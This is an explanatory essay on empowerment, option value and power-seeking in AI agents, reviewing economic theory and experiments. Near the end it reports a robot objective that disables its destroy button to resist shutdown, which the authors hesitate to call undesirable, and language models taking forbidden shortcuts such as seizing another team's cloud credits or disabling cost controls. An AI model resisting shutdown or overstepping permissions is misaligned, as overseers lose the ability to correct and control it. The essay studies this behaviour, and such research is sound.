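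Kreps's theorem also works in the other direction, which makes a hidden objective harder to detect. An agent that ranks menus by counting the dishes satisfies both axioms. Its ranking can be represented by one possible taste for each dish, under which that dish is worth 1 and every other dish 0. Summed over these tastes, the value of a menu is the number of dishes on it. So when every action has one certain result, an agent that maximises one-step empowerment ranks menus exactly as an agent that expects to want a single thing but has no idea which.

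An observer who sees only the choice of menu can't tell these two agents apart. The later choice of dish is more informative, because an agent that always insists on having stew available but never orders it probably doesn't have a taste for stew that would explain its choice of menu.

In Kreps's model, several different lists of tastes can fit the same ranking, even for a person who really is uncertain. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed this ambiguity by enriching the set of things a person can choose between. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. So an agent that is uncertain about its future tastes may still have a reason to give up an option, if it expects to misuse it.

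### When the agent finds out

POWER has nearly the same form as Kreps's sum, with states in place of menus, reward functions in place of tastes, and the best total reward the agent could collect in place of the best dish. An agent that will learn its reward function only after it has moved should therefore go to the state where something very close to POWER is highest. Here the range of reward functions represents the agent's own beliefs about what it will turn out to want.

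This argument depends on when the agent learns its rewards. The table shows a patient agent at the junction, with each place's reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| When the agent learns its rewards | Best first move | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Before it moves | Towards the best place | 5/6 |
| After its first move | Always right | 4/5 |
| Never | Either way | 1/2 |

An agent that learns its rewards after its first move behaves like an option-keeper at the junction, going right even in the one case in five where the closet will turn out to be best. Once it learns its rewards, it gives up its spare options, as the prize-hunter does. An agent that never learns its rewards gains nothing from having four places to choose from, because it has no basis for choosing between them.

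Turner and colleagues study the agents in the first row, which already know their goals. Uncertainty about goals gives an agent a separate reason to go right, but only if it must move before it learns its goal and expects to learn it later.

### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by the economist Claude Henry both introduced the idea in 1974. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

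Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the original argument with a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now or in the next period. Development is permanent. The planner knows this period's benefits but not the next period's, and will learn those before the next decision. If P and D are the next period's benefits from preserving and developing the land, then

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

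The first term is what the planner can expect if it chooses after the news, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses before. The difference is never negative. For an agent in the hall of the building, it is 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10.

Fisher and Hanemann's worked example, which is partly hypothetical, concerns a perennial wild relative of corn from the Mexican state of Jalisco. They assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat leads to a useful new crop, with benefits of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that development brings benefits, of up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation, but the option value is $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore wait unless development brings at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the current period.

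A hypothetical example shows what each condition contributes. A robot carpenter has one plank, and its customer wants either a shelf or a table. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer wants a shelf. The right piece of furniture is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Cutting the plank for a shelf now is worth 70 on average, while waiting for the customer to say which they want is worth 100, so waiting gains 30. If the robot could buy another plank for 5 and start again after a mistake, cutting now would be worth 98.5 on average, and waiting would gain only 1.5. If the customer were never going to say which they want, waiting would gain nothing.

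The robot must also be able to get the information without committing to a choice. Fisher and Hanemann assume that research on the wild plant, not development of the land, reveals what the plant is worth. If the customer could judge only a finished piece, an idle robot would learn nothing. Even with a positive option value, cutting at once would be better if the loss from delay exceeded 30. Fisher and Hanemann's proof also covers only all-or-nothing choices, and the case for holding back is less general when the question is how much to develop.

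Under these conditions, option-keeping that comes from uncertainty is much narrower than a drive to keep options open. The robot has a reason to protect the plank until it hears from the customer, but no reason to collect planks that neither piece of furniture would need.

### From information to reward

Two theorems connect information-theoretic objectives to doing well on unknown rewards. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) considers programs that practise before anyone gives them a reward. Such a program learns a set of policies, called *skills*, chosen to maximise the mutual information between the skill in use and the states it visits. This objective resembles empowerment, with whole policies in place of action sequences.

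They prove that the average of these skills is the best starting point for a reward that an adversary picks afterwards:

smallest worst-case value of [regret after adapting + D] = largest I(states; skill)

Regret is how far the adapted policy's reward falls short of the best possible reward. D, the penalty for adapting, is the KL divergence between the distribution of states the policy visits after adapting and the distribution it visited at the start.

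For a patient agent in the building, the best set has five skills, one for ending up in each place, and uses them equally often. The mutual information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the average policy ends up in each place a fifth of the time. Whichever place the adversary rewards, adapting the average policy to spend all its time there takes 2.32 bits. A starting policy that ended up in the closet 60% of the time and in each other place 10% of the time would take 3.32 bits to adapt if the reward were in one of the rooms.

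The best starting policy therefore locks the agent in the closet one time in five, rather than always keeping it in the hall. This does no harm because the agent starts again from the junction once it has a reward. The program keeps its *policy* easy to change without needing to keep the building's doors open. So although the theorem derives an information-maximising objective from uncertainty about rewards, the result is not power-seeking in the world.

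The theorem also assumes idealised learning, in which the agent adapts in one exact step and doesn't have to explore to find out how its policy should change. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the skills don't cover every possible reward. Outside special cases, the method finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of policies that could be best for some reward may grow exponentially. With five states and four actions, that could mean five skills for as many as 1,024 policies.

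Their guarantee concerns the worst case, whereas POWER is an average. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) studies average performance for systems that must act well as soon as someone describes a reward, with no further learning. When the rewards are white noise, meaning that each state's reward is random and unrelated to the others, his objective is almost the same as that of VISR, an existing method for discovering skills. But he finds that training only on these dense random rewards tends to produce narrow features, so preparing for random goals doesn't guarantee broad abilities.

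The other theorem is about helping a person whose goals the machine doesn't know. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to maximise the human's *effective empowerment*, which is the information that the human's actual actions carry about later states. They prove that, for a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the human's effective empowerment, J is the reward the human collects on average over possible goals, and β measures how reliably the human picks better actions. For example, if β is 5 and E is 1, J must be at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

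The bound guarantees some reward when empowerment is high, but reward can also be high without high empowerment, and the assistant that maximises one need not maximise the other. Myers and colleagues also assume that the human's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, so everything the human can control matters to some possible goal. The bound can fail without this assumption, because a person can have great influence over things that serve none of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes such cases.

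More importantly for option-keeping, the proof assumes that the human's state in the distant future is independent of the present state and action, given how the human and the assistant behave. This can't be true in a building where doors lock for good. The assumption also means that the information can measure prediction without lasting influence. An action with no lasting effect can still predict where the human will be, because both depend on what the human wants. Salge and colleagues were careful to exclude this kind of correlation from empowerment, as when an umbrella "predicts" wet streets. The theorem is therefore least informative about irreversible choices, which are the reason quasi-option value matters.

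### Many tasks in training, one task at a time

Companies train general-purpose systems on a very wide range of tasks, but this doesn't necessarily make the systems uncertain about their goals, because a system can still have full information about which task it is doing.

Suppose designers put a robot at the junction thousands of times, each time with a note that names one of the five places as its target. The best policy is to read the note, go left for the closet and go right for anything else. Over training, the robot goes right four times in five, but on each run it loses no reward by giving up the other places. The designers' objective averages reward over tasks, and the robot can get the full reward on each task separately.

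If the designers instead leave the notes in the hall and the closet, the robot has to move before it can read one. It now does best to go right every time, which succeeds 4/5 of the time, compared with 1/5 for going left. The tasks and rewards are the same as before, but moving the notes has made keeping options open part of the objective.

A chatbot that answers a single question is in much the same position as the robot that reads its note first. If the request is ambiguous, as the customer's was, the chatbot has a reason to avoid irreversible steps until it understands the request. But it can usually ask what the user means. If asking a question lowers the carpenter's payoff by 1, asking is worth 99, and the carpenter needs no extra planks or tools to keep both possibilities open.

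### Agents that keep running

Uncertainty about goals matters more for an agent that works for months with the same files, accounts and budget. It may know exactly what today's task is but have no idea what next month's will be. Anything it deletes or spends today will be gone when the next request arrives.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build this situation into an agent's reward. They wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their reasoning is that a broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for the state in which it finishes its current task:

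extra reward = β × average over future tasks of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the future task from that state, and β sets how much future tasks count. This is again the best attainable value, averaged over goals.

Suppose the agent can finish its current task in the closet for a reward of 1 or in the hall for 0.8, and each of the five places is equally likely to be its next target. With γ at 0.9, the average over those targets is 0.2 from the closet and 0.74 from the hall, so the agent chooses the hall whenever β is above 0.37. Like an empowerment maximiser, it accepts a lower reward to keep more options, but only because it expects another task.

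The extra reward can also set the agent against other people. Once a person eats some food, no future task can involve it, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away first. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary agent that follows a default course, such as doing nothing. The slower of the two determines how much credit the agent gets for a future task. If the agent could finish in two steps and the imaginary agent would need five, the agent is credited as if it needed five. It therefore loses reward by destroying options that would have existed anyway but gains none by creating new ones. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when each action has only one possible result. In small grid worlds, the agent with the comparison left the food alone and avoided side effects, while the agent without it interfered.

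So even an agent that prepares for unknown tasks doesn't have to accumulate power, provided its designers can specify a sensible default. That can be difficult. If the agent already runs a warehouse, for example, "doing nothing" might mean letting the shelves empty.

Most designers don't add a term for keeping options open, but an ordinary objective can imply one. If training rewards an agent for its performance over a whole year of requests, the agent has a reason to keep backups, unspent money and access to its accounts. It has no such reason, however long it runs, if training rewards each task separately and ignores the state the agent leaves behind. How much the agent should keep depends on which requests it can expect. If no likely request needs more than four computers, a fifth is useful only as a spare. An agent that might receive any request would have a use for almost anything, and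 its objective would be much closer to an empowerment maximiser's.

### Habits from training

A system that always knows its task could still have learned to keep options open. In the junction example, suppose the note names the closet only once in a thousand runs. A robot that always goes right and reads the note afterwards succeeds 99.9% of the time. Training then does very little to teach it the exception, so it may keep going right even when the note clearly names the closet.

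Training on long sequences of requests seems a more likely source of such a habit, because the agent should then prepare for the next request. An agent that learned to save credentials and leave money unspent during these sequences might do the same on a single task, even though no further requests will follow. Practising varied skills in an environment that resets would be less likely to teach this habit, since the skills include walking into the closet.

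The earlier workshop test could be adapted by credibly telling an agent that its current task is its last. If it kept options only because more work might come, it should now spend the money or hand back the credentials whenever doing so helps with the task. If it kept options out of habit, it might continue to keep them until it had trained on tasks that really were the last.

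## Whether keeping options open amounts to power over people

An agent may keep its options open, for whatever reason, without taking anything from anyone. People mainly fear that a machine will leave them unable to get what they want. An option score is a poor guide to whether that will happen, even when it measures people's own options.

### Influence that serves no goal

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) relate a person's empowerment to their ability to attain goals. They start with a list of goals the person might have and ask how likely the person would be to attain each one if they pursued it. *Individual power* combines these chances into one number. *Goal revelation* is the number of bits that an observer who watches what happens learns about which goal the person was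 pursuing. They prove that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and presses the matching button on a machine. The machine delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. An observer who sees a drink knows what the person wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor is 0.53 bits, the amount the observer would learn if the machine delivered the wrong drink in the other 10% of cases. Empowerment is the ceiling because the person's goal affects the world only through their actions, and empowerment is the most information those actions can transmit.

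The converse guarantees don't hold. If someone swaps the wires behind the two buttons and people keep pressing them as before, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but nobody gets the drink they wanted.

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach their goal. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has three moves and one of four possible goals, and a robot decides which controls work. If the robot turns on a board of seven switches and blocks the way to the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each move. That allows 8³, or 512, different histories, so empowerment is 9 bits, although the switches serve none of the goals. If the robot instead freezes the board and opens the way, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none. That allows only 13 histories, so empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised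 the person's empowerment would therefore turn on the board and block the way to the goals.

These figures count whole histories. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition counts only final states but gives the same ranking, with 64 settings of the board (6 bits) against five final positions (2.32 bits).

An AI that controlled many lamp switches would have high empowerment but no power that people need to fear. Low empowerment doesn't show that an agent is harmless either, because a valve that can cut off a town's water may give its owner only 1 bit, the same as a lamp switch.

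The board is an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, any of which could be the goal. The probability of each action leading to each outcome was set randomly. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%.

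Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the paper understates the agreement by likening it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also fairly mild, since the state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But the simulation favoured agreement because it had no useless switches and no crossed wires, and the rankings diverged further as the number of actions and outcomes grew. Real environments have many of both, and most don't matter to people, who care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies.

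For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a check that needs only records of what users wanted and what they got. Suppose there are ten possible goals, users attain the one they pursue 80% of the time, and a typical interaction satisfies two of the ten, so that a goal picked at random would be satisfied 20% of the time. The gap between 80% and 20% implies at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation, and a steady fall in this figure could be a sign that users were losing control. Anyone using the check also needs to look at the success rate, because a system that reliably thwarted its users would produce a positive figure too. They recommend the check only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

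### When one agent's options cost another's

Sometimes designers want a machine to take options away. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built a computer-controlled opponent for a dungeon game. On each turn it chose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its possible influence on what the player senses

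Each term covers the next three steps. The last term keeps the opponent close enough to interfere later. Ignoring that term, an action that reduced the opponent's empowerment by 0.6 bits and the player's by 1 bit would raise the score by 0.2, so the opponent would accept the loss.

The player wins by reaching a certain tile, but the opponent can't sense whether the game has been won or lost, and its formula has no term for winning or injury. The opponent has a reason to wound the player because the designers made the chance that a character's action works proportional to its remaining health. A player with one of two health points left fails at half of its actions, on average.

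Guckelsberger and colleagues varied the levels, the rules and the characters' abilities, and report that the same formula kept producing sensible hostile behaviour. Different weights produced different characters, from opportunists to "super-villains". The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works or how much it hurts players. The team had earlier used the same approach to produce a companion, by giving the player's empowerment a positive weight instead of a negative one. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues mention the risk that anyone could turn their own assistant against its user by making the opposite sign change.

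Agents can also restrict one another when each considers only its own options. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear approximation of Tiomkin and colleagues to several agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own influence. In the smallest test, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each pendulum had its own motor, sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead.

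When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. So a strong agent can gain empowerment by holding a weaker one back, although Gallow's point that disempowering others can close off options may apply in other settings. When the researchers made the right pendulum maximise the left one's empowerment, the left one could stand upright with motors too weak to lift it alone.

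Another simulation used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without any further motive, the flock settled on a single direction and each agent lost influence over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In this case, the agents mostly protected one another's options by protecting their own. In another run, 99 agents acted to increase the empowerment of one leader. They lined up with each other while the leader travelled against them, which kept the leader free to move differently but reduced their own freedom to do so.

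An assistant can reduce people's options even when its objective includes neither its own options nor theirs. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and others to serve the user's inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander.

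They then measured how much influence the bystander had over its own future position, and compared this with its influence in the same layout when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence, across 100 layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's inferred goal |
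|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

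Freezing made the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. The other assistant estimated empowerment by assuming that the bystander would wander at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence than the 96%. The paper's definition counts any loss, however small. The program that generated the layouts also put boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander often had more to lose than to gain. Even so, the assistants that pursued an ordinary goal did at least as much damage as those that maximised an option score, which fits the any-goal view.

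Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised that empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and note that no weighting is obviously correct.

### Giving people the options instead

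Several researchers have proposed that machines should maximise people's options. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. A robot can't easily apply a word like "harm", whose meaning lawyers still dispute. Salge and Polani therefore use measures of potential influence to represent self-preservation, protection of the human and responsiveness to what the human does.

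They also wanted something better than a kill switch, because stopping a robot during a vital job could hurt someone. They treat these measures as secondary to the robot's main task, useful for choosing between actions that would do the job equally well, and don't present them as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to assistants that don't know what a person wants. An assistant that guesses the goal may guess wrong and take the person to the wrong place. The assistant in *AvE* gets an extra reward for the person's empowerment, so it clears a path and lets the person choose where to go. In practice, the researchers replaced channel capacity with a simpler measure of how varied the reachable final states were. Their experiments, which included real users, suggest that guessing works better when the list of possible goals is short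 and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the empowerment reward could significantly raise people's success rate.

Such an assistant can get in the way of someone who has made up their mind. If a person in the hall of the building wanted to be in room 2, an assistant that only maximised their empowerment would have a reason to block the door. Myers and colleagues describe this as perhaps the main risk of their approach. It arises when pursuing one goal limits a person's ability to pursue others. They also assume there is only one person to help, so their method doesn't cover bystanders.

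Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid the first problem by counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes. For each goal that a person might have, the robot estimates C, the chance that the person would attain it. With the exponent they recommend, the person's individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can get either of two things for certain has 1 bit, while someone with a half chance at each of four things has 4 × ¼ = 1 and therefore 0 bits.

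The robot then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

This sum runs over people and gives most weight to those with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. If one of them loses that bit, P is negative however much the other gains, so the robot can't justify taking one person's last choice to benefit the other. But with three people, large enough gains for two of them can outweigh the third one's loss. Multiplying I by a constant ξ prevents gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others from outweighing one person's loss. For eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

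In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive most of these formulas from axioms, add up power over time, and work out how the robot would behave in simple cases. The robot favours actions with higher long-term scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because any such measure probably misses some aspects of power.

This robot expects people to make mistakes, and it offers them a limited number of options, whereas an empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible. When the exponent on C is 2, the number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. If β is 3, the robot offers about 19 options. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time and care slightly about delay (a discount factor of 0.99 per step), the robot asks for confirmation once before acting. This raises the person's discounted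 chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it a little. The robot also makes binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for that person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but not that it would stay safe with many people and a very capable robot.

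One of the derived behaviours, resisting shutdown, looks much like the power-seeking that worries safety researchers. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power by 10 bits. It leaves the pause button on only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in 11 steps. The robot places no value on its own survival or options. It resists shutdown because it is useful to someone, which is the kind of instrumental reason that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, because it happens only when it raises people's power as the formula measures it. Their answer depends on how well the formula measures power and how accurately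 the robot estimates its own usefulness.

They admit that the approach could fail in other ways. A robot that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain power faster than they do. It might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead to a bad outcome for everyone, as in some cooperation problems. Its model of the world might drift towards convenient errors. Someone also has to decide who counts as a person. They call for independent teams to attack the whole approach.

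The scores also depend on how designers list the goals. If they list 100 shades of wall paint as separate goals and leaving the house as one, a robot that could provide either the paint or an unlocked door would score the paint at 6.64 bits and the door at 0. Trivial options would again inflate the score, as the useless switches did. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could exploit the choice of list, and they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is safe to maximise on its own.

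A subtler weakness is that C includes whatever a person can get with the robot's help. Someone who could get anything, but only by asking the robot, would score very high while depending on it entirely. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that at every step there is a small chance it will break down or start working against people. The robot would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it, though someone would have to choose how large to make that chance.

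### Who gets the key

Suppose a robot finds the only key to a workshop, and the key adds 2 bits to the options of whoever holds it. Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 3. If the workshop's tools are useful for things Ana and Ben might want, these bits measure individual power as well as empowerment.

| What the robot maximises | What it does with the key |
|---|---|
| Its own empowerment | Keeps it |
| Its own empowerment minus Ana's and Ben's | Keeps it, and looks for more to take |
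| Ben's empowerment | Gives it to Ben |
| Ana's and Ben's empowerment added together | Gives it to either |
| Heitzig and Potham's P | Gives it to Ana |

P is 2 if Ana gets the key and 0.91 if Ben does. If the workshop contains only switches that serve nobody's goals, the robots that maximise empowerment behave as before. The robot that maximises P becomes indifferent to who has the key, and Ana and Ben lose nothing that matters to them if another robot keeps it.

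Whether an option-keeping objective is dangerous therefore depends on whose options it counts and which ones. Counting only people's useful options is much safer than counting the machine's, but the robot that maximises P might still keep the key if it expected to open the door more reliably than Ana would. Ana and Ben could then use the workshop whenever they asked, but only as long as the robot kept opening the door for them.

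## What trained systems and people have been seen to do

The earlier workshop test, which offers an agent useless options at a small cost, could distinguish between the three positions if experimenters ran it on agents with a known, fixed target. Suppose an agent starts with 100 credits and has to file one report, after which its work is over. Its score is the number of credits it has left. It can buy a key to a database for 1 credit, and it knows exactly what the key will do.

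| Key on offer | Drive view | Any-goal view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 5 credits of work on the report | Buys | Buys | Probably buys |
| Opens a database the report can't use | Buys | Declines | No general pattern |
| Saves 5 credits but locks a colleague out | Buys | Buys | No general pattern |

The useless key is the most informative of the three. The experimenters should also offer a picture for 1 credit, since an agent that buys both the useless key and the picture may just be careless with money. On the sceptical view, what an agent does with the useless key or the harmful one depends on what it happens to value.

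The studies closest to this test each omit at least one part of it. Experiments with pendulums and grid-world agents can't settle the question, because designers such as Schneider and colleagues built the option-keeping reward into them.

### People in an alchemy game

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with earth, fire, water and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations. The average player made 158 attempts and ended up with 51 elements.

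The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. A human, made from life and clay, leads to 83 other elements, while an alien, made from life and space, leads only to a UFO. Players can't see these recipes in advance, so the researchers approximated players' intuitions with neural networks that used the meanings of words to predict which combinations would work and what they would make.

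The researchers paired each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen instead, then tested which scores predicted the choice. The best model combined empowerment (coefficient 0.38) with a preference for elements the player had seldom used (coefficient 0.22). A coefficient of 0.38 means that one extra unit of the empowerment score multiplies the odds of a choice by about 1.46. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game left those on the screen, but empowerment still predicted choices after the researchers controlled for this.

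Players might only have been trying to avoid failed combinations, which make nothing and so can't be empowering. To check this, Brändle and colleagues matched successful choices with successful alternatives and failed choices with failed ones. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, though with a coefficient of only 0.08. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making empowering elements, but less likely to do so after combinations that merely succeeded.

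However, anyone who wants to discover many elements also has a reason to make the human before the alien, because the human leads to 83 further discoveries and the alien to only one. A wish to collect elements therefore predicts much the same behaviour as a drive to keep options open. Brändle and colleagues also acknowledge that players may set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell or chicken soup.

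The game could become a proper test if experimenters paid players only for making chicken soup and showed them the full recipe. They could then charge a small fee for an element that leads to dozens of others but not to soup.

Brändle and colleagues ran two smaller experiments with a simplified version of the game. In one, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played with the same recipes but saw scrambled pictures and uninformative names such as "Nank" and "Fold". Empowerment predicted people's choices when the names and pictures were ordinary (coefficient 0.30), but not when they were uninformative (−0.05).

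Brändle and colleagues conclude that people use their knowledge of the world to find empowering elements. The second group may have had the same drive to find them, but those players had no way to tell which elements would be empowering. In both experiments, the researchers also paid people for making new elements, so an element that opened up more options also gave players more chances to earn money.

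### Playing without a goal

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. Players could look for food, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, but saw no score. Tools don't help a player survive in this game, so players who made them were doing more than staying alive.

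Adults and children with higher empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe. But part of this correlation comes from how the researchers measured empowerment. They added up each player's one-step empowerment over all states, and assigned very little to states the player had never explored. Someone who explored 20 states would usually have a higher total than someone who explored 10, whatever their reason for exploring.

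The comparison with trained agents is more informative. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded some agents for reaching varied states, some for finding novel ones and some for unlocking achievements. They did not reward any for empowerment, because calculating it took too much computation. The agents rewarded for achievements ended up with more empowerment than those rewarded for variety. This fits the any-goal view, since agents with an ordinary goal gained more control than agents whose objective sounds much closer to keeping options open. But the variety reward may have failed for a practical reason. Lidayan and colleagues suggest it could have drawn agents to meaningless changes in what they saw, much as path entropy draws an agent into the dice room.

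People playing Crafter have no fixed goal, so we can't tell which of their options are useless to them. A player who uses time and wood to make a pickaxe might want it for its own sake.

### Influence in language models

Language models usually have a target, because someone gives them a task. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the effective empowerment of language model agents, as Myers and colleagues did for people. To apply the measure to text, Song and colleagues trained a program to recognise when different descriptions refer to the same situation.

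Agents built on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B were tested in WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. In three of its four domains, agents with more empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

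These correlations suggest that capable agents have more influence over their surroundings, but not that they want it. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

They also turned off the automatic login on a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for valid entries and −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) A sharp rise in the estimate could therefore alert a human supervisor that an agent had gained new powers. It wouldn't reveal the agent's motive, because this agent had to log in to do its job. Testing for motive would require a second password, for an account that didn't help with the task.

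In one case from the same study, an agent did pursue useless options. In 43 of 106 runs on WebArena's copy of Reddit, the Qwen agent left the test site for other websites. It reached many irrelevant pages, which raised its empowerment score even though it did badly at its tasks. Song and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion between the copy and the real site, though a drive to keep options open might also produce such wandering. The destinations support their explanation, since more than half of the outside visits were to the real Reddit and another 18% were to its help pages. An agent that valued options for their own sake would have had no reason to prefer Reddit.

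Mistakes can inflate the empowerment score in other ways too. In a simulated retail service desk, the smaller models called tools that didn't exist and got back many different error messages. This gave them higher scores than a larger model, although all of the models failed nearly every task.

### Shortcuts that break the rules

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to the discriminating test. They gave ten language models seven computing tasks of the kind a remote assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. For instance, a model could take another team's cloud credits without approval, or disable the cost controls that were about to end a training run. Each model attempted eight variants of every task, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

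Blocking the official procedure, so that a forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 extra cases in the 210 runs of that variant. The any-goal view predicts such an increase, because the shortcut had become more useful. The view fits less easily with the finding that telling the models success was critical had no comparable effect.

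Even when the official procedure was blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in at least seven runs out of ten, although this meant they could not complete the task. The baseline and the blocked variant together had at most 86 cases, so the blocked variant had at most 59. The models also differed greatly from one another, with two Gemini models responsible for 57 of the 86 cases. Sceptics would expect this sort of variation if the behaviour depends on how developers train each model.

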